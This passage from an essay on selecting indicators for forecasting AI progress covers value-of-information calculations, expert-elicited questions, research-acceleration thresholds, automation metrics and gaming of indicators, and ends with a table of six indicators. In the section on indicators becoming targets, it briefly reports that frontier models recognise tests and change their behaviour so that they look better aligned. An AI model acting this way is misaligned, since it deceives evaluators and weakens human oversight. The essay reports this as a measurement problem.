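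Filtering a model in this way relies on its most extreme futures, where it is least likely to be accurate. A forecaster should also ask whether the measurement is wrong. Suppose the forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that the measurement was badly off, and that a bad measurement would have a 30% chance of giving a reading this high. If the model is right that a sound measurement would have a 4% chance of doing so, the chance of a bad measurement rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.036), or 45%. An error in the model could also explain the surprise. Lifland and colleagues looked for one but reached no firm conclusion.

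### What an indicator is worth before anyone reads it

Since collecting data takes time, it helps to estimate an indicator's value in advance. One way is to calculate how much uncertainty the indicator is expected to remove. Let p be the probability of the early hypothesis, and score the outcome as 1 if that hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) at even odds and zero when the answer is certain.

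Take an indicator that reads high with probability 0.75 under the early hypothesis and 0.25 under the late one. From even odds, a high reading raises p to 0.75 and a low reading reduces it to 0.25. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 in both cases, so

expected variance = 0.5 × 0.1875 + 0.5 × 0.1875 = 0.1875

The indicator should remove a quarter of the original uncertainty.

An indicator that provides much stronger evidence when it fires can still be much less useful overall. For example, an alarm might sound with probability 10% under the early hypothesis and 1% under the late one. Its likelihood ratio is 10, and hearing it would raise the forecast from 50% to 91%. But it sounds only 5.5% of the time, and silence barely changes the forecast. The expected variance after checking the alarm is 0.240, so it removes only about 4% of the uncertainty.

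This calculation also shows that an indicator can change too slowly to help with a given question. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines will probably last until about 2030 whichever hypothesis is true, so checking its market share every year until 2028 would remove almost no uncertainty about the date of a superhuman AI researcher. It could still help answer a different question, such as whether export controls on EUV machines will work in 2035.

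### A test with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried choosing indicators this way. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records on many kinds of prediction, from May 2022 to October 2023. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. An event had to be at least 10% likely, though it could depend on an earlier event having happened.

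The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have taken away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement. A case counts only if it meets a stated threshold, such as preventing 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much learning its answer should change a forecaster's mind on average, as a percentage of the maximum possible. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two prediction platforms.

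| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI takes away many people's assets, votes or freedoms | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A computer passes a version of the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on compute | Platforms | 0.13% |

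Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that interviews can produce questions forecasters consider more informative. It does not yet show that the answers would make their forecasts more accurate, because the scores depend on how forecasters expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when questions start to resolve in 2030. The comparison also favoured the new method somewhat, since the platforms' users had chosen questions for their own interest rather than as evidence about extinction.

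The ranking would probably change with the hypothesis. Restrictions on compute scored poorly as a sign of extinction, but they would be highly informative about whether governments can control who trains large models. The ranking also depends on who makes it. The experts tended to value questions about alignment more than the superforecasters did, although the samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

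The method takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A small team could do a simpler version by asking two people who disagree about AI to write down their probabilities for each candidate indicator. The team would then keep the indicators that would change both people's minds.

### Matching an indicator's speed to the forecast

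The right mix of fast and slow indicators depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, and informed people's AI timelines differ by more than a decade. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Full automation is a more demanding milestone, but that does not explain the whole disagreement. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, gives more than 50%.

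A yearly series will provide one more reading before the end of 2027 and 13 before 2040. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend monitoring several indicators in real time.

Thirteen readings of a slow indicator are worth less than they seem, because each is close to the one before. If φ is again the fraction of a departure that remains after a year, n yearly readings tell us as much about the indicator's usual level as

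(n − (n − 2)φ) / (1 + φ)

independent readings would. With n = 13 and φ = 0.9, the answer is only 1.6. Suppose each independent reading was 1.2 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Thirteen of them would take a forecaster from even odds to 91%, but 1.6 would lead only to about 57%. Even by 2040, then, a slow indicator may provide little evidence about which hypothesis is true.

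Slow indicators are still useful for forecasts about 2027, but for a different purpose. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives that year, they can help predict who will control it and which governments could intervene, because the companies that own most of the compute will probably be the same as today, and the law will probably be much the same unless Congress acts quickly.

Forecasts of timing depend more on fast indicators and need frequent revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. For 2040, the problem is instead that few of today's tests will still be useful. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years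 of release.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly without more computing power. Capability growth alone would not distinguish their views, but pairing this fast indicator with a slower one, the growth of the labs' compute, is a good way to test them. Kokotajlo's view becomes more likely if capability grows much faster while compute growth stays the same, and Erdil's becomes more likely if capability speeds up only when compute does.

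### Readings that should change a decision

The last step is to decide in advance which readings would lead to action. Otherwise people can reinterpret an unwelcome reading after it arrives. Let F be the cost of acting unnecessarily and M the cost of failing to act when the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that the early hypothesis is true, and that failing to prepare would cost twice as much as preparing unnecessarily. It should act once that probability exceeds one third. The odds have to rise from 1:4 to 1:2, so any reading with a likelihood ratio above 2 is enough. If failing to prepare would cost nine times as much, the threshold would be 10%, and the ministry should already be acting.

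Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume a long wait for AGI. One is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are concrete enough to be useful, although people could disagree at length about what counts as "substantially automating".

Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic set a threshold with two conditions. Its progress had to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase had to be plausibly due to AI rather than to extra compute or other inputs.

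In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already met it.

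The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

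A better rule would specify the measure, the baseline period, who makes the estimate, and what to do when the estimate's range includes the threshold. For example, a company could commit to act once an outside evaluator thinks there is at least a 30% chance that progress has doubled. Under that rule, METR's central estimate of about two would almost certainly have triggered action in November, even if the exact figure were slightly below two.

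### Measuring the automation of AI research

Any small set of indicators should cover AI that speeds up AI research, because it could change everything else quickly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking it, several of which are structural.

One indicator is the capital share of research spending, the percentage that goes to compute instead of people. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending to run larger experiments, the share rises to 89% without AI replacing anyone.

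Another metric is how a company divides its compute among different kinds of research work. Automation could shift compute towards running AI models inside the company, since thousands of AI agents need chips to run on. Outsiders can estimate some of this from public sources, but only the companies know the full division. The two metrics together would be more convincing than either alone. If the capital share rose while internal use of models grew and the number of human researchers fell, larger experiments would be a much less likely explanation for the higher capital share.

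A third metric covers oversight. The company would measure what proportion of AI-written code and analysis has defects, and compare work that humans reviewed closely with work they barely reviewed. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the most demanding metrics to collect. They would be especially worried if the defect rate rose while companies used AI for more of their high-stakes decisions.

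Staff surveys are easier but less reliable. METR (2026) criticised the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the way it framed the questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Even an accurate survey would measure something different from overall progress. Cotra's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes partly from extra training compute and partly from better methods. If each supplied half of it before, and compute growth does not change, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
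2. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling it takes nine times as much work.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary speed-up today may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. A threshold of "twice as fast" would therefore mean very different things depending on whether it applied to the staff or to overall progress.

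The AI Futures Project has also changed its fast indicators. It had relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to replacing human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. Revenue also scored fairly well with McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters. Its advantage is that it rises only when customers spend more, though a price cut could reduce it while AI was becoming more useful.

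Sarma and colleagues want the labs to track automation internally in a standard format that they could share if coordination became necessary. A lab may hesitate to publish such figures on its own because they could help competitors or attract regulators. The review therefore suggests industry-wide agreements or government-arranged information-sharing.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator often becomes less reliable once somebody gains by changing it. It was useful because it tended to change along with something important, but people under pressure look for the easiest way to change the reading, which may leave the important thing unchanged. For example, a company that wanted a lower capital share could move some computing costs into another budget without hiring any more researchers.

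Even partial cheating can make an indicator much less informative. Suppose companies learn to turn half of all high readings into low ones. The earlier indicator, which read high with probability 0.75 under the early hypothesis and 0.25 under the late one, now does so with probabilities 0.375 and 0.125. A high reading is still three times as likely under the early hypothesis, but a low reading is now only weak evidence for the late one. The expected variance rises from 0.1875 to 0.229, so the indicator removes only a third as much uncertainty as before. If companies hid high readings only when the early hypothesis was true, a high reading would also become weaker evidence, with its likelihood ratio falling from 3 to 1.5.

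AI models can affect a reading too. Chan and colleagues point out that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so tests for misalignment could make models look better aligned than they are. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

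Structural indicators are often harder to manipulate. Someone has to sell chips or buy fewer to reduce the hyperscalers' share of compute. But changing a definition can be easy, and a hyperscaler could move its chips into a separate company it still controls. The best protection is to use a source the company doesn't control, such as customs records, and to pair it with a measure that would be hard to manipulate in the same way. For capability tests, Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test questions and benchmarks that change every month.

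A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a high reading leads a government to prevent an accident, the record will show a high reading and no accident. Anyone evaluating the indicator should therefore record how people responded to each reading, as well as what happened afterwards.

### A set of six

The set below covers when advanced AI will arrive, who will control it and whether governments can intervene. It includes only one measure of automation, because the others would often give the same information. It leaves out the size of the largest training run, which became a poor guide to capability once most new Claude models turned out to be below 10²⁶ FLOP. It also leaves out gallium production, whose HHI would probably be close to 10,000 under any of these hypotheses.

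Nobody has tested this set, and a reader with a different decision to make should change it. Someone writing a state law on safety reports, for instance, would care a great deal about the legal score but little about the Chinese lithography figure. Before using the table, readers should write down the probability of each reading under both hypotheses, then check after a year or two whether those probabilities were reasonable.

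| Indicator and definition | Source | Update interval | Hypotheses it separates | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership: the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute | Epoch AI | Quarterly | Five companies still own most compute in 2030, or ownership has spread | Owners may not know what their customers are training |
| Labs' share: the part of the world's running compute that five large labs use | Epoch AI | Irregular, at least yearly | The labs can keep growing faster than the world's compute until 2030, or they reach a ceiling first | The figures for Google and Meta depend on guesses |
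| Chinese lithography: immersion DUV and EUV machines that Chinese companies deliver to chipmakers | Trade press and company reports | Yearly | Export controls still limit Chinese chipmaking in 2030, or they no longer do | A delivered machine may not produce good chips in volume |
| Close rivals: developers whose best model is within 100 points of the leader | Arena | Monthly | The race stays close until 2028, or one developer pulls away | Companies may hold back their strongest models |
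| Power to block a release: a score from 0 to 3, for written rules and for practice | Laws, orders and company announcements | Monthly, and around scheduled dates | A government can stop a dangerous release in 2028, or it can't | Informal requests may leave no public record |
| Research acceleration: how much faster AI makes progress in AI | METR and company reports | Irregular; quarterly would be better | A superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2028, or later | The best evidence is private and comes from one company |
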